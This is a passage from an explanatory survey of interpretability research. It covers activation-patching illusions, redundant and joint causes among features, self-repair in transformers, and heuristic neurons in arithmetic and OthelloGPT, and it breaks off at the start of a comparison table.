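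They show that the test used to detect illusions can reject a correct answer. In the three-unit network, most of the third unit's direction has no effect on the output. Patching along the part that remains, $(0,\, 0.4,\, 0.2)$, changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, so this direction fails the test even though it plainly carries the signal. Rescaling the remaining part to length 1 restores the full effect, but it does the same for the illusory direction, whose remaining part points the same way. Either way, the test can't expose the illusion in this network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda themselves note that the distinction between the two directions is artificial in their small example, since rotating the hidden units makes the directions swap roles.

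Wu and colleagues' reply also questions the evidence from real models. The MLP direction changed GPT-2's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. This objection is weaker, because several components usually contribute to a choice, and removing nearly half of GPT-2's average logit difference cuts the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Their criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is more damaging. That experiment derived each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may simply make the model return one answer.

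A later paper turns part of the dispute into a measurement. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare the effect of a learned direction with that of copying the whole activation at the same place. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two runs' activations and $g$ the gradient of the output. To a first approximation,

$$\text{effect along } d = (g \cdot d)(d \cdot \delta), \qquad \text{effect of the whole activation} = g \cdot \delta$$

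The effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an effect of the opposite sign. With $\delta = (1, 0)$ and $g = (1, 1)$, the whole activation has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between $\delta$ and $g$ has an effect of 1.21, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of -0.21. With $g = (0, 1)$, the whole activation has no effect, but the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5, which is the patching illusion.

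Training that keeps rewarding larger effects selects for such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz ran distributed alignment search on fourteen models at the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the input. With the usual training objective, editing the learned direction had a larger effect than this in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, typically by a factor of 1.6 to 3. When they changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect of changing the input, the typical gap shrank to 3%.

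They recommend reporting the effect of copying the whole activation beside the effect of every learned edit. If copying the whole activation does nothing, a successful learned edit there isn't evidence that the network uses that location. The learned direction may still be a good one if both have an effect and the learned edit's is larger. The learned direction in GPT-2's residual stream also had a larger effect than copying the whole activation, which removed 123.6% of the logit difference. As Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge, the comparison can't settle whether to call the excess an illusion or a latent ability of the network. But an ability that only an edit can activate didn't cause the unedited model's choice.

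### When a feature fires and what it does

Even a feature that the model uses may have a misleading label. Researchers often check a label by steering at a single strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered features over a range of strengths in both directions and found that the type of effect could change.

Their clearest case is a feature in Gemma 2 2B that fires when the model disclaims human feelings or compares itself with people. When asked open-ended questions about its interests, the unedited model made such disclaimers in 97% of replies. Turning the feature down reduced this to 61%, as expected from its label. But the model also began using a collective "we" in every reply, up from 6%. The replies remained as varied as ordinary text, so the model's language had not broken down.

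A similar feature in a small Qwen model replaced disclaimers with a contemplative voice, but only 12 of 96 replies passed a check for repetition and variety. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened the 50 highest-ranked features in that model and found no other coherent switch. They show that a feature's label can miss an important effect, but not how often this happens.

The switch is also evidence that the feature can control the choice, not that the model normally uses it to choose. The push on Gemma's feature was about a quarter of the average length of the residual stream and was applied at every token. At ordinary strengths, the label might describe the feature's effect well enough. Neither a label alone nor a large push can settle whether a feature that fires on ambiguous requests makes an agent ask about Sam's draft. Adding and removing the feature at its ordinary values would test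 that directly.

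## Why do the effects of single features fail to add up?

In Che and Li's experiments, adding a direction for unfamiliar names made Llama abstain far more often, but removing it changed little. Gemma showed the reverse. Both results make sense if the effect of one feature depends on which other features are active. Three models small enough to work out by hand show how this dependence works.

### Three small models

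In each model, $L$ is the logit difference, and the model chooses A when $L$ is above 0 and B otherwise. A feature has the value 1 when it is active and 0 when it isn't.

Suppose that two features are *redundant causes*, so that either is enough by itself:

$$L = 4\max(a, b) - 2$$

If option A is to ship Sam's draft, feature $a$ might be "only one draft matches the name" and feature $b$ might be "the user had this draft open a minute ago". With both active, $L = 2$ and the model chooses A. Removing either one alone leaves $L$ at 2 because the other is still active. Removing both lowers $L$ to -2 and flips the choice. The separate effects sum to 0, but the joint effect is 4.

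With a minimum in place of the maximum, the features are *joint causes*, which work only together:

$$L = 4\min(a, b) - 2$$

$L$ is again 2 when both features are active. Removing either one lowers $L$ to -2 and flips the choice, so each has an effect of 4 and the separate effects sum to 8. But removing both also lowers $L$ to -2, so the joint effect is only 4.

Finally, suppose that five features vote:

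$$L = f_1 + f_2 + f_3 + f_4 + f_5 - 2.5$$

With all five features active, $L = 2.5$. Removing one feature lowers it to 1.5 and removing two lowers it to 0.5, so the model still chooses A. Removing any three gives -0.5 and flips the choice. The effects on $L$ add up, but the effects on the choice do not, because the choice depends only on the sign of $L$. Removing features one at a time and counting flips would therefore miss all five.

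An experimenter can also start with every feature at 0 and restore one at a time. In the first two models, this gives the opposite verdict from removal:

| Model | Effect of removing one feature | Effect of restoring one feature | Effect of changing all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant causes | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Joint causes | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Vote of five | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The *interaction* between two features is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each:

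$$I_{ab} = \Delta_{ab} - \Delta_a - \Delta_b$$

The interaction between two features is 4 for the redundant causes, -4 for the joint causes and 0 for any two voters. In the two-feature models, it equals the effect of restoring a feature minus the effect of removing it, so measuring both effects also shows how much the feature's effect depends on its partner.

*Shapley values*, which come from the theory of cooperative games, are a popular way to divide a joint effect among its causes. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes to $L$ over every order in which one could switch the features on. In the redundant model, whichever feature comes first adds 4 and the other adds nothing. In the joint model, the first adds nothing and the second adds 4. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so in both models its value is

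$$\tfrac{1}{2}(4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 2$$

The two values correctly sum to the joint effect of 4. But they are the same in both models, even though removing one feature flips the choice in the joint model and has no effect in the redundant one.

The interaction has opposite signs in these two models, but different rules can also produce the same interaction. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compares a rule that needs either of two features with a rule that needs both, measuring effects by adding features to an average input. The interaction under the "either" rule is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0.75 = -0.25$ on an input where both features are high. The interaction under the "both" rule is also $0 - 0.5 - 0 + 0.25 = -0.25$ on an input where one feature is high and the other low. The paper tells the two cases apart by comparing a feature's effect alone with its effect in context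 and checking whether the remaining features reproduce any lost effect.

### Which feature tipped the choice?

Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about cases like these. The usual legal test is the *but-for test*, which counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Researchers apply this test when they say that a feature tipped a choice. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the idea from David Hume to David Lewis and argues that interpretability researchers assume it whenever they edit a component and look for a change.

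The test fails under *overdetermination*, where each of several causes is enough to produce the effect. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Neither throw passes the test, because the bottle would have broken without that throw. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) gives the standard usage, in which a cause is overdetermining if it contributes to an effect but is not necessary for it.

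John Mackie proposed a looser test in 1965. He held that a cause is at least an *INUS condition*, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. For example, a short circuit can't burn down a house alone, but it can if there is flammable material nearby and no sprinkler. That combination wouldn't be sufficient without the short circuit, though a house can burn down in other ways. In the vote of five, any three active features are enough for A, and each feature belongs to six of the ten possible groups of three, so all five are INUS conditions. The phrase "at least" allows for causes that are sufficient alone, as each feature is in the redundant model.

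Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of *actual cause*, meaning the cause of one particular event rather than a general tendency. It uses the but-for test, but lets the investigator hold other variables at chosen values. In the redundant model, the investigator can set $b$ to 0, and then $a$ alone decides the outcome. The definition also requires that the cause still be enough to produce the outcome under such changes, and that it include nothing unnecessary.

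Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, tightened the rule so that the investigator may hold other variables only at the values they actually had. Since $b$ was actually 1, the investigator can no longer set it to 0. Neither redundant feature is then a cause by itself, but the pair is a cause and each feature is part of it. Halpern's own example is a forest fire that follows both a lightning strike and a dropped match, and its equations use the same maximum and minimum. Applied to the three models, the tests give these answers:

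| Test | Redundant causes | Joint causes | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | neither feature | each feature | no feature |
| Mackie | each feature | each feature | each feature |
| Halpern and Pearl's versions | each feature | each feature | each feature |
| Halpern's modified version | the pair together | each feature | any three together |

The modified version is the most useful for predicting the result of an edit, because it returns the smallest sets of features whose removal flips the choice. In two of the three models, no single feature was enough to change the choice, so it would be a mistake to keep looking for one.

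If only three of the five voters are active, $L$ is 0.5 and removing any one of them flips the choice. In a model that combines heuristics by voting, easy choices should therefore have no tipping feature and close ones should have several.

The definitions also differ on *preemption*, where one cause acts first and stops another from acting. Suppose Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, so Billy's rock hits nothing. Under the but-for test, neither throw again counts as a cause. Under Halpern's modified version, Suzy's throw is a cause because the bottle would not have broken without it if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. An investigator can apply the same test to a network by removing a component while holding any backup components at their values from the ordinary run.

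Every such verdict depends on the choice of variables. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, note that the same event can be a cause in one model of a situation but not in a closely related one. For sparse features, the dictionary supplies the variables. If a dictionary merged $a$ and $b$ into one feature, that feature would pass the but-for test. If a larger dictionary then split it into two redundant features, neither would pass, even though the network had not changed.

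### Backups and self-repair

Preemption occurs in real networks. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified the three name-copying heads in GPT-2 small. Removing all three at once reduced the logit difference between the names by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the name, and the researchers labelled the eight most influential ones "backup" heads. Four of these closely resembled the original three.

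A circuit can lack backup heads and still get a high faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues compared their full circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup heads and the heads that push towards the wrong name. The simpler circuit matched the whole model's average logit difference at least as closely as the full circuit did. They suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, so that it learns to work without them.

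McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They removed one attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and measured how the direct contributions of later layers changed. A later attention layer often contributed more, which they named the *hydra effect*. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, differences in the removed layer's contribution accounted for 92% of the variation in the response.

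Rushing and Nanda (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024) removed individual attention heads in several model families, using ordinary training text instead of a narrow task. They define *self-repair* as the part of a head's direct contribution that the rest of the network makes up for. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the network overcompensated, and removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

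Some of this compensation comes from normalization rather than backup. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the network divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

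Another part comes from components that normally cancel each other. Suppose a head raises a logit by 1 and a later neuron responds by lowering it by 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that small numbers of such neurons accounted for much of the repair, but the neurons differed between prompts. For one head, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

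This kind of cancellation is common even in unedited models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that adjacent layers write partly opposing vectors in five of seven model families, with an average cosine of about -0.2. A layer corrects more when the layer before it has written more strongly. Removing a layer's output should therefore also remove part of the next layer's correction, which would make the first layer look less important. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

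Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is a limited problem for finding circuits, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even if compensation hides much of their effect. That is reasonable for listing important components, but less reassuring for working out whether removing one would flip a choice, since that depends on the size of the effect that remains after compensation.

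### How much the two directions disagree

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) revisited the name task in GPT-2 small and measured the effects of restoring and removing each head on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Restoring the most important name-copying head raised the logit difference by 2.58, but removing it lowered the difference by only 0.29. Out of 144 heads, it ranked first by restoration and twelfth by removal. Four of the backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th by restoration and between 15th and 128th by removal.

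Ranking by restoration misses different heads. Nine heads help detect that a name has appeared twice, and all nine are among the top 26 by removal. Only one is in the top 26 by restoration, because the other eight have almost no effect until the heads that use their output are also working. These eight resemble the joint causes in the small model.

Three of the four heads that resemble the name-copying heads had almost the same effect whether or not the name-copying heads were removed. A true backup should matter more once those heads are gone. The clearest backup was a different head, whose effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31.

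Removing more components can do less damage. Removing the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the model while the circuit was intact, and removing them alone lowered the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit was removed, they pushed the output towards the wrong name, so removing them as well raised the logit difference by 1.08.

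Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive what controls the disagreement. Let $\delta_c$ be the change in a component's output between the two inputs, $\delta_r$ the change in everything that reaches later layers by other routes, and $\bar{H}$ the average matrix of second derivatives of $L$. For a smooth network,

$$\text{effect of removing } c - \text{effect of restoring } c = \delta_c^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_r$$

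The gap is small if the two inputs are similar or if later layers respond almost linearly. In GPT-2 small, the rankings by removal and restoration had a correlation of 0.996 on verb agreement, where the inputs differ by one word. On the name task, the correlation was 0.92 when the contrast swapped the two names and 0.51 when it replaced them with three unrelated ones. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15 with the unrelated names. Vig and colleagues may have found that direct and indirect effects roughly added up because their contrasts changed only one word.

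A similar contrast input has a drawback, however. After the names are swapped, each sentence still repeats one name, so the experiment hardly tests the heads that detect repetition. All four heads that detect repetition by matching an earlier pattern drop out of the top 26 under this contrast. The effects add up better partly because the experiment now misses some of the mechanism.

### Editing features in groups

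The easiest remedy is to measure the effects of both removal and restoration and compare them. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort the connections in a circuit this way. Connections found only by removal form AND gates (joint causes), those found only by restoration form OR gates (redundant causes), and those found by both form "adders" (votes). In GPT-2 small, OR gates almost always linked heads with the same function, while AND gates usually linked heads with different functions. Adders contributed the most to the output.

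These results are some evidence of simultaneous redundancy in GPT-2 small. Mueller said in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in large language models, and GPT-2 small is not large. The results also help explain why circuits vary from run to run. A search that rewards small circuits needs to keep only one connection from each OR gate, and which one it keeps can depend on chance. On the name task, using both directions reduced the average difference between pairs of 1,000-connection circuits by about 90 connections for one search method. But the labels depend on how many connections the researcher keeps in each direction, and the combined circuits were no more faithful than the ordinary ones.

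Measuring single features in both directions can still miss everything. Suppose that a choice needs one feature from each of two redundant pairs:

$$L = 4\min\big(\max(a, b),\, \max(c, d)\big) - 2$$

Removing any one feature when all four are active changes nothing, and neither does restoring any one when all four are inactive. An experimenter has to remove $a$ and $b$ together, or restore $a$ and $c$ together, to see an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda show that patching the downstream component where two signals combine has an effect both when removing and when restoring, so the experimenter can find such groups by working backwards from that component.

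Another approach is to search for a *minimal sufficient set*, a group of features that keeps the choice at A when everything else is off, but no longer does so if any member is removed. A simple search removes features one at a time and puts back any whose removal flips the choice. This takes only about one test per feature, but it finds only one such set. In the vote of five, it keeps whichever three features it tests last. All ten groups of three are equally good explanations, and a researcher who reports only one will wrongly treat the other two features as irrelevant.

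Researchers can also measure interactions between pairs. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) measured them among ten internal units of DNABERT-2, a model trained on DNA sequences. The sum of the single effects predicted the results of new combined edits slightly worse than always guessing the average ($R^2$ = -0.02). Fitting a separate weight for each unit raised $R^2$ to 0.52, and adding a term for each of the 45 pairs raised it to 0.89. One pair accounted for most of the interaction, and the researchers had chosen the ten units in advance, so the gain may not be typical.

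A sum of single effects cannot represent a product such as $ab$, even with more data. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) illustrates this with an artificial system of 64 components and four known effects, some of which involve pairs. Methods without pair terms always explained less than half of the variation in new tests, while a method with pair terms recovered the effects. Pair terms can still miss redundancy among three features. If $L = 4\max(a, b, c) - 2$, removing any one or two of the features from the full run changes nothing, so every pair interaction measured there is zero.

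Testing every combination would settle these questions, but $n$ features have $2^n$ subsets. That is 32 for the five voters, about 67 million for the 26 heads of the name circuit and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. The 144 heads form only 10,296 pairs, so measuring every pair is feasible. Methods such as SPEX and ProxySPEX reduce the work further by testing a chosen sample of combinations and assuming that only a few interactions matter.

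Testing only a sample of combinations can easily miss the ones that matter most. Wang and colleagues checked their circuit by comparing it with the whole model after removing the same heads from both. The results agreed closely when the researchers removed random sets of heads or all the heads with one function. When they searched for the sets that produced the largest gap, adding one head at a time, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads with different functions, and the researchers could not explain most of them.

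## Does a catalogue of heuristics explain a whole skill?

A long list of features may not explain a skill if the features' separate effects don't sum to their combined effect. The most complete lists so far are for arithmetic and the board game Othello. Both have exact rules, so researchers can generate as many problems as they need and check every answer.

### How a model subtracts 68 from 226

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four language models, chiefly Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 - 68 =". Each number, including the answer, is a single token, so the model chooses the whole answer at the equals sign, from about 1,000 numbers.

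Activation patching revealed a three-part circuit. The first MLP layer adds numerical information to each token, such as whether the number is above 100. A few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the last position, and the MLP layers from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four basic operations. About 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of the last 16 layers were enough for high faithfulness.

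The researchers measured performance as the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit, so a faithfulness of 0.96 doesn't mean that the circuit gets 96% of the answers right. Suppose the circuit gives the correct answer a logit of 19.5 and a wrong one 20, a ratio of 0.975. If the ratio is 0.5 with everything ablated, faithfulness is $(0.975 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.95$, even though the circuit answers wrongly.

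The individual neurons are easier to interpret. One in layer 24 fires when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to the answer's digits or to its remainder after division by some number. Some respond to a property of one operand, such as whether it is even, and mostly pass information to later layers.

Rules this loose can still single out one number. Suppose that three neurons fire on 226 - 68, and each adds 2 to the logit of every number that fits its rule:

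- The answer lies between 150 and 180.
- Its tens digit is 5.
- It ends in 8.

The correct answer, 158, fits all three rules and gets 6, while numbers such as 152 and 168 fit two and get 4. But all three conditions concern the answer, so the rules don't explain how the neurons get enough information about it to fire.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least one named rule. The matching was fairly loose. If a rule covers 1,000 problems, a neuron gets the label when as few as 600 of them are among its own top 1,000.

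They then zeroed all the neurons that matched a given rule. On problems that fit the rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, more than it fell on other problems. The model still solved about two-thirds of the problems that fit the rule, partly because other rules also favoured the right answer. Removing neurons from several rules that fit the same problem lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer reduced it almost to zero.

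### Why the list does not predict the errors

Llama3-8B gets 97% of these additions right but only 84% of the multiplications. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 solved problems with 50 failed ones and found that more heuristic neurons matched the failed problems. If the model failed because it lacked the right rules, fewer should have matched. The neurons' total push towards the correct answer was slightly lower on the failed problems.

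The three rules for 226 - 68 show how this can happen. Suppose the tens-digit neuron fires weakly and adds only 0.3 to 158, the range neuron adds 2 to 158 and 2.5 to 168, and the third neuron adds 2 to both. Then 158 gets 4.3 and 168 gets 4.5, so the model answers 168, although the same three rules apply as before. To predict this error, a researcher would need to know how strongly each neuron fires on this problem and how much it adds to each competing answer. The comparison of solved and failed problems measured only how much the neurons promoted the correct answer, which may be why the difference was so small.

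In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) provide stronger evidence that activation strengths matter. They gave Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems, and found a core of neurons that mattered in all three forms. They then took calculations that a model solved as code or as a word problem but failed as symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of the multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

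The failed runs therefore had the neurons they needed, but these activated at the wrong strengths. The experiment doesn't show why. The successful run may already have computed the answer by these layers, in which case the copied activations supplied it. The labels also varied with the form of the problem. On average, only 31% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same kinds of rule in all three forms.

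Weighted rules can predict errors in a simpler task. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The first quantity has the larger number but the smaller unit, so two simple cues conflict. The researchers fitted regressions to predict how strongly a model preferred one quantity over the other. The table shows the share of variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences that each regression explained on new comparisons of metric lengths. In the close comparisons, the larger quantity was at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

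| Information given to the regression | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| True ratio of the two quantities | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Each quantity's size on a common scale, in coarse steps | 0.713 | 0.027 |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| All heuristic cues | 0.886 | 0.687 |

In close comparisons, the true ratio predicts almost nothing about the model's preference, while the two crude cues predict most of it. The regression's weights come from the model's answers rather than its internals, so the regression alone describes behaviour without explaining it. But Sasaki and colleagues also used distributed alignment search to find and edit subspaces for the differences in number and unit. These edits changed the answers as predicted more often than edits based on the other accounts they tested. Extending this to arithmetic would be much harder,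 because two cues account for most of the model's preference here, while a single arithmetic operation involves thousands of neurons.

### Two more orderly accounts of addition

Neurons that look like separate rules may also be parts of a procedure. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. For example, they ran a model on 347 + 231, which is 578, but gave the units group its activations from 261 + 512, which is 773. If the groups work independently, the model should answer 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps in addition problems produced the predicted answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds.

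This is good evidence that the model handles the digits partly separately, but the description is coarse. About 60% of the neurons in a typical layer belonged to one of the groups, and the main experiments left out problems that involve carrying.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose a single algorithm for addition. They found that three models represent a number as both a position along a line and positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, which together form a kind of helix. The models could then add by rotation, just as moving a clock's hour hand forward four hours from 9 brings it to 1.

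The helix and the bag of heuristics may describe many of the same neurons. If $s$ is the sum, a neuron that follows $\cos(2\pi(s - 8)/10)$ is most active when the sum ends in 8. A catalogue of heuristics could list it as "the answer ends in 8", which would be accurate but would leave out the neuron's place in the larger procedure. Nikankin and colleagues argue that periodic features are only part of the mechanism, alongside many other kinds of rule.

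### The patterns on an Othello board

In Othello, a player places a disc on an empty square so that it and another of the player's discs enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. OthelloGPT is a transformer with eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, that learned to predict the next move from lists of random legal moves. It has to work out which discs are where, then find the legal moves. Researchers can read the board from its activations with linear probes.

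In 2024, researchers looking for rules inside OthelloGPT had the most success with the rules it uses to find legal moves. Altogether, 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. They found 610 neurons that detected groups of these patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. A score of 1 means that a neuron fires whenever one of its patterns is present and never otherwise. In layers 4 to 6 alone, such neurons covered 75.2% of the patterns.

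Removing the pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5 percentage points on average, while removing those in layer 7, the last layer, raised it by 15 points. Because OthelloGPT was trained on random games, it should give every legal move the same probability, and the last layer probably lowers the probability of moves that earlier layers have raised too much. Two neurons can therefore detect the same pattern but have opposite effects on the move's probability, so a list of what neurons detect isn't enough to predict the effect of removing them.

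Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Some of the rest may depend on combinations of more than four conditions.

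They then tested whether the trees correctly identified what the neurons do. For each square, they picked two patterns that make a move there legal, and zeroed the neurons that the trees linked to one of them. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with that pattern and 8% of positions with the other. It fell below a hundredth in 7.7% of the first group and 0.76% of the second. The trees clearly identify relevant neurons, but in most positions the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms also promote the moves.

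How well decision trees explain features may depend on the layer and on the board descriptions available to the trees. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, applied decision trees to the transcoder features of a model that plays on a 6-by-6 board. The trees matched 58.1% of the features in layer 0 with an F1 score above 0.99, but only 1.8% in layer 5. According to the thesis, the main obstacle was a lack of suitable board descriptions for the trees to use.

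Researchers have had less success explaining how OthelloGPT keeps track of the board. One neuron follows a rule that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. The neuron sometimes fires when it shouldn't, and later layers correct the mistake.

A bachelor's thesis proposed a family of such rules, in which each neuron would detect a particular number of discs to flip in a particular direction, ending at a particular disc. In two example positions, a single neuron appeared to cause the flip. The student then ablated every neuron except those that matched the rules for the current move. The network predicted the flips no better than it did with all its MLP neurons ablated, except in later layers, where many neurons matched a rule and so were kept. Unless the code had a bug, which the student couldn't rule out, this disproves the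 proposed set of rules, though other sets could still be right.

### When local rules are a good algorithm

A list of local rules may be close to the best that a transformer of this size can do, even though it can look like a poor substitute for a real algorithm. A person follows an Othello game by updating the board after each move. OthelloGPT can't do this, because a layer can use only what earlier layers computed at previous moves. If layer 5 completes the board for one move, layer 5 can't start from that board at the next move. Instead, the network has to combine partial estimates from many moves in only eight layers.

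Finding legal moves also takes many separate checks. Even with a general rule for enclosed lines, a model would have to apply it to every square and direction in a single pass, so separate detectors for the 1,036 patterns might need no more computation. A complete set of accurate detectors would express the rule of Othello exactly, case by case, because a move is legal if and only if at least one of its patterns is present.

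This argument is plausible but untested, and the person who proposed it was unsure whether a more compact solution exists. OthelloGPT may have more neurons than it needs, which would let it memorise many special cases. Training networks of different sizes could show whether smaller ones find more general rules.

### Rebuilding a skill from its rules

The strictest test of a catalogue is to compute answers from its rules and their strengths alone, without using the network's activations. These answers should match the network's on new problems, including its mistakes. For example, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that OthelloGPT gives little probability to illegal moves early in the game but 7.1% at move 58. A catalogue of OthelloGPT's rules should reproduce this rise.

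The arithmetic circuit doesn't pass this test, because its 200 neurons per layer kept their real activations. Singh and colleagues came closer by replacing the well-described neurons in several layers with the decision trees that described them. OthelloGPT still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas removing the same neurons sharply reduced its accuracy. But the researchers kept the poorly described neurons, the attention heads and all of layer 7. They also gave the trees the true board position, so the trees would have had the right input even if the network no longer represented the board correctly.

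Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced more of the network. In GPT-J, they fitted a formula to the input of each of the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of the total, and mean-ablated the rest. Accuracy was about 75% of what the same neurons achieved with their real inputs. However, the formulas include the sum $a + b$ as well as the two numbers, so the rebuilt neurons receive the answer they should help compute. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they don't know exactly how the model computes the sum from the two numbers. The rebuild also requires about 124,000 fitted numbers, 27 per formula, for a task with 10,000 possible problems.

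Written explanations have done much worse. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried to replace part of one layer of the small model Pythia-160M:

1. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features to imitate the layer's MLP, with 32 features active at each token.
2. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature from passages where it fired.
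3. Llama 3 8B read each explanation and a new passage, and predicted how strongly the feature would fire.
4. The researchers put the predicted activations into Pythia and measured how well it predicted the next token.

Pythia did about as badly as it did with the layer's output set to zero. The main problem was false activations. Wrongly activating just 1% of the inactive features would add about 330 false activations to the 32 real ones. The actual rate was about 20%, or more than 6,000 false activations per token. Adjusting the predictions to match each feature's usual range of activity removed many false activations, but also many correct ones.

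Stronger models could probably write and apply more precise explanations. But if they mistook more than one in a thousand inactive features for active ones, false activations would outnumber real ones.

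## Do causal features predict what a model does on unfamiliar inputs?

An explanation that can't reproduce a model's answers may still help predict when those answers will be wrong. Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They began with tasks the model usually got right and used distributed alignment search to locate the variables behind its answers. Then they changed details that shouldn't matter, such as pricing an item in lire instead of dollars, and tried to predict which answers would be correct.

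### Checking whether a known mechanism still works

The more successful of their two methods, *counterfactual simulation*, tests whether the model still computes the variables behind its correct answers on familiar inputs:

1. Collect familiar inputs that the model answered correctly, the "verified" inputs.
2. Run the model on the new input and save the part of the activation that represents the variable.
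3. Copy that part into the model's run on each verified input.
4. Count how often the model then gives the answer that the copied value implies.

With $k$ verified inputs, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of verified inputs that give the implied answer}}{k}$$

Suppose the earlier question, whether a price lies between two bounds, is now in lire and the price is too low. Copying the variable "above the lower bound" from this question into a verified question whose answer is "yes" should change that answer to "no". If this happens for 18 of 20 verified questions, the score is 0.9 and the method predicts that the model's answer to the lire question is right. If the unfamiliar currency has disrupted the comparison, the copied value will rarely have the expected effect. In the simplest tasks, where one variable determines the answer, the researchers take the implied answer from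 the model's own reply to the new input.

*Value probing* takes less compute. It trains a linear classifier on verified inputs to distinguish the variable's possible values, then uses the classifier's confidence on the new input as the score. A prediction of "false" with 98% confidence suggests that the model computed the variable normally, while 55% confidence suggests that it did not.

The table compares both methods with two standard methods on five of the ten altered settings. The first standard method uses the model's confidence in its own answer (the best of four variants), and the second trains a probe to predict correctness from the last token of the prompt. The figures are AUC-ROC, the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

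| Task and change | Model's confidence | Correctness probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
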